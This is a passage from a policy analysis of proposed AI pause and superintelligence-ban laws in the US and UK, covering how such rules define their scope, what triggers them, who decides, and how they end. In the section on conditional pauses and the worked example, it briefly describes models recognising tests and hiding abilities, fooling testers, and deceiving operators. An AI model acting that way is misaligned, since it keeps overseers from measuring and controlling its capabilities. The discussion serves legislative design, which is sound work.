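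Bostrom's 2026 paper describes how such a ban could continue without anyone intending it to be permanent. People who are neither old nor seriously ill may gain from waiting a few more decades for safer AI. If such people are always in charge, they may postpone the launch, and their successors will have the same reason to postpone it again when the new date arrives. Competition between countries would probably prevent this, but a single international body with broad control over timing might face no competition.

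Bostrom also expects the length of a halt to depend on how it begins. If the leading developer pauses voluntarily to test its system, the pause will probably end when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. He thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Persuading the public that superintelligence is evil may therefore make a halt easier to win but much harder to end.

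## Writing rules that stop dangerous systems and can later be relaxed

Legislators can make a halt easier to end by deciding how it will end before they impose it. Careful drafting can reduce both the risk of allowing dangerous AI and the risk of banning useful AI, because many bad rules are vague or out of date and would fail however strict they were. It can't remove the tradeoff entirely, because officials who don't know whether a system is dangerous have to either allow it or stop it while they find out, and either decision will sometimes be wrong. Drafters have to settle what the rule covers, what triggers it, who decides and what ends it.

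### What the rule covers

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September 2026. The first summary of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act included systems that match human abilities. The version they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it also covers any system able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

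The bill would also ban much less capable systems, because it covers anything with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, counts six such traits. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside the company that made it. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

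Today's best models probably have the research trait already. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories are developing now, which is hard to dispute given the wording it quotes.

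Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Many medical systems would be unaffected. A program that reads X-rays, for example, needs far less computing than the bill's limit for advanced systems, and it has none of the traits reported.

Drug discovery is a harder case. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported making their drug-discovery software search for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A regulator could decide that such a program helps weapon designers, even though its makers use it to find medicines. General-purpose models that help doctors and scientists would face the same limits as any other frontier model.

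The British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and Labour MP Alex Sobel presented in September, has a narrower definition. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This comes close to describing the harm itself. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so the draft also restricts steps that might lead to such a system.

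It lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human control. Anyone who deliberately works to materially improve one of these skills could go to prison for life. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

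The table applies the main definitions in both texts to five kinds of AI.

| System | Sanders and Casar's bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small program that reads X-rays | Legal | Legal |
| Drug-design program that can also find nerve agents | Banned if it counts as uplift for chemical weapons | Legal while chemists direct it |
| Chatbot on sale now, trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned if it has one listed trait; otherwise its maker will need a federal charter | Legal to run, but risky to improve |
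| Agent that runs an online business by itself | Legal if it is small and has none of the listed traits | Improving its ability to earn money could be a crime |
| System that carries out AI research by itself | Banned | Building it is a crime |

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti thinks the American bill is unlikely to get through a Republican Congress. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Even Sobel has used more than one definition of superintelligence. Another of his proposals defines it partly by its ability to "upend international stability" (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch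 Amendment*).

The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call for a ban that Hinton and Bengio joined, covers much less. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not apply to a drug-design program or an AI that runs an online shop. The ban could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support, though these conditions are vague. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence is permanent, and ControlAI's has no end date.

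### What triggers it

Many AI laws and bills apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about twice that. Such a threshold helps because a developer knows the number before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. LawAI, an AI law research institute, accepts that thresholds are arbitrary, as is the choice of 65 miles an hour over 66 for a speed limit. It still considers them necessary for keeping laws narrow, as long as governments update them.

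A fixed computing threshold can become too strict and too lenient at the same time. More ordinary products cross it as chips get cheaper, while better training methods let developers build dangerous systems without reaching it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a developer could match a system trained at the threshold with half as much computing a year later.

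| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 8 × 10²³ |

After four years, a developer could match the original model and stay below even the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a model's results by letting it compute longer while it answers. The finished model's training total may not reflect either method.

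A conditional pause stops work on an AI model only if tests show that it has a dangerous ability. A regulator first names the ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a virus. Testers choose tasks that measure it and set a failing score before they know which company will reach it. They test each large model during training and again before the company starts using it internally. If a model fails, the company has to stop training or using that model, but it can keep selling older ones. The company may resume once it has the required safeguards, such as security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model.

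In 2023, Anthropic voluntarily promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A law with the same condition would be a performance standard, like the noise limit that American regulators now propose in place of their speed limit for aircraft. A harmless model could be sold no matter how much computing was used to build it. A pause could also end without a new law, because the company would know what it had to fix.

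Other proposals let officials decide when to intervene. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). ControlAI's draft includes a similar power to issue emergency directions, even to companies that have broken no rule. These powers let officials respond to dangers that tests weren't designed to detect, but companies can't know beforehand what will lead to an order.

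The main objection to conditional pauses is that tests may come too late. A model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Users may discover an ability months after release, when someone connects the model to better tools. Accidents can also happen during testing, as several did in summer 2026. Even an accurate warning helps little if the next model becomes dangerous before anyone has built the safeguards.

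Regulators can answer part of this objection by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and companies need eight months to build safeguards. The ability will grow fourfold in that time, so the trigger must be a quarter of the dangerous level. If the safeguards take 16 months, it must be a sixteenth, and the rule will stop many harmless models. The American and British lists of precursor traits are extreme versions of an early trigger. Regulators could stop fewer harmless models by requiring only better security at the early level and a full stop at a higher one, much as the biologists at Asilomar matched their precautions to the danger of each experiment. No margin would help if a model could consistently fool its testers, which is the best argument for a stricter limit set in advance.

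### Who decides

As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares them based on Hashim and colleagues' account.

| Proposal | Sponsors | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
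| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

If companies need approval before release, as under MONITOR, a backlog at an understaffed regulator delays every model and could become a de facto ban. Where companies may release a model unless officials object, the same backlog lets dangerous models through. To avoid both problems, legislators have to pay for enough testers and set deadlines. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees to pay for reviewers and, in return, accepts target dates for its decisions. An AI regulator could work the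 same way, although it would need much shorter deadlines.

SAFE AI's resident evaluators could ease some of the worry about late testing, since they could see a model before its developer finished it. In a letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies also asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them internally. But most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, and laboratories may replace their best models several times before then.

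The choice of agency affects which mistakes are likely. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so its officials may hesitate to stop an important product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. ControlAI's draft gives the decisions to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for public safety and would expect more blame for an attack than for a delayed medicine. Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department that would enforce the ban, among other duties, so its officials would have little reason to recommend lifting it.

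All three proposals would leave stricter state laws in place, so the federal government could relax a rule while California or New York kept a similar one.

### What ends it

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so supporters have to win a vote to keep the law instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. This works best when both sides need something from the renewal. For example, the US law on drug review fees expires every five years. The FDA wants the money and the companies want quick decisions, and Congress has renewed the law each time after the two negotiated changes.

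Renewal can also become a habit, as it has with the American budget provision against inherited gene editing. Sometimes a useful law expires by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. An AI law could lapse in the same way just as models became more dangerous. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect to expire.

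Legislators can put time limits on permissive rules too. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. That would give Congress time to write national rules, and states could act again if Congress failed to write them.

ControlAI's draft limits its temporary powers better than its permanent ones. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. The minister must also review the precautions required of developers at least every six months and show that they go no further than the danger requires. But the ban itself has no such review. Monitoring of chip suppliers is also easier to extend than to cut back, because the minister can add a supplier to the list of monitored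 companies by sending a notice but needs Parliament's approval to remove one.

The American bill's pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so opponents of AI could prolong it by refusing to fund the department or confirm its leaders. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. A better condition would be one that neither side could easily control, such as an independent finding that specified safeguards work.

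Different parts of a law can expire at different times. Testing offices and incident reports place little burden on developers and become more useful with experience, so legislators could make them permanent. Bans and numerical thresholds do more harm when they go out of date, so they could expire after two or three years unless the regulator published evidence for keeping them.

### Two ways to keep options open

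*Radical Optionality* (2026) proposes that governments build their capacity now and avoid heavy rules. They could keep records of who owns large numbers of chips, for example, or hire people who know how to test models. This work would block no useful products and would let officials act faster if the danger became clear.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that waiting destroys the power to restrain AI. This worry is reasonable, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public, and businesses that come to depend on AI will resist limits on it. A government that waits may no longer be able to choose the strict option.

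Which of them is right depends partly on how much warning governments will get. If clear evidence of danger appears two years before the harm and a law takes one year to pass, building capacity first is enough. If the evidence appears only three months before, officials will need legal powers already in place. Legislators could pass an emergency power now and leave it unused, as Lieu and Moran's bill would allow. That would address much of the case for acting early without restricting today's products, but a president who didn't believe in the danger might never use the power.

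Waiting for strong evidence also has consequences. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence to those that helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They would therefore begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and give outside researchers access to models. People who fear a lasting ban could accept most of these rules, since better evidence can also justify relaxing a rule. But officials would still have to decide what to do about a model that seemed dangerous before the evidence was complete.

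### A worked example

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, shows how the four questions apply to a single bill.

The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their purpose. Small medical programs and most everyday software would be exempt. According to CongressDocket, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If Congress left the definition unchanged for seven years and training became twice as efficient each year, a developer could match a model the law originally covered with less than 1% of the computing and avoid the law.

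**Trigger.** Developers would have to put covered systems through a government testing programme before deploying them. The testers would look for signs of loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators. But the bill sets no passing score, so the testing would produce the kind of evidence Casper and colleagues want without automatically stopping a model that did badly.

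**Who decides.** The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the programme. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The department has experience with secret and dangerous technology because it maintains America's nuclear weapons. But Congress would have the final say on any lasting restriction, and it might take years to decide.

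The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That makes a lasting ban unlikely, but the testers would lose their jobs the day the threshold expired, even if they and their records were still useful.

Congress could fix much of this with modest changes. It could let the department update the threshold every year and block a model for up to six months if it failed a named test. The department would have to publish its reasons for any extension. The blocking power could expire after three years while the testing office stayed open. Legislators would still have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. They could allow the model to be sold if the doubt was about a repairable harm, such as minor fraud, but delay it if the doubt was about whether it could help someone make a contagious virus.
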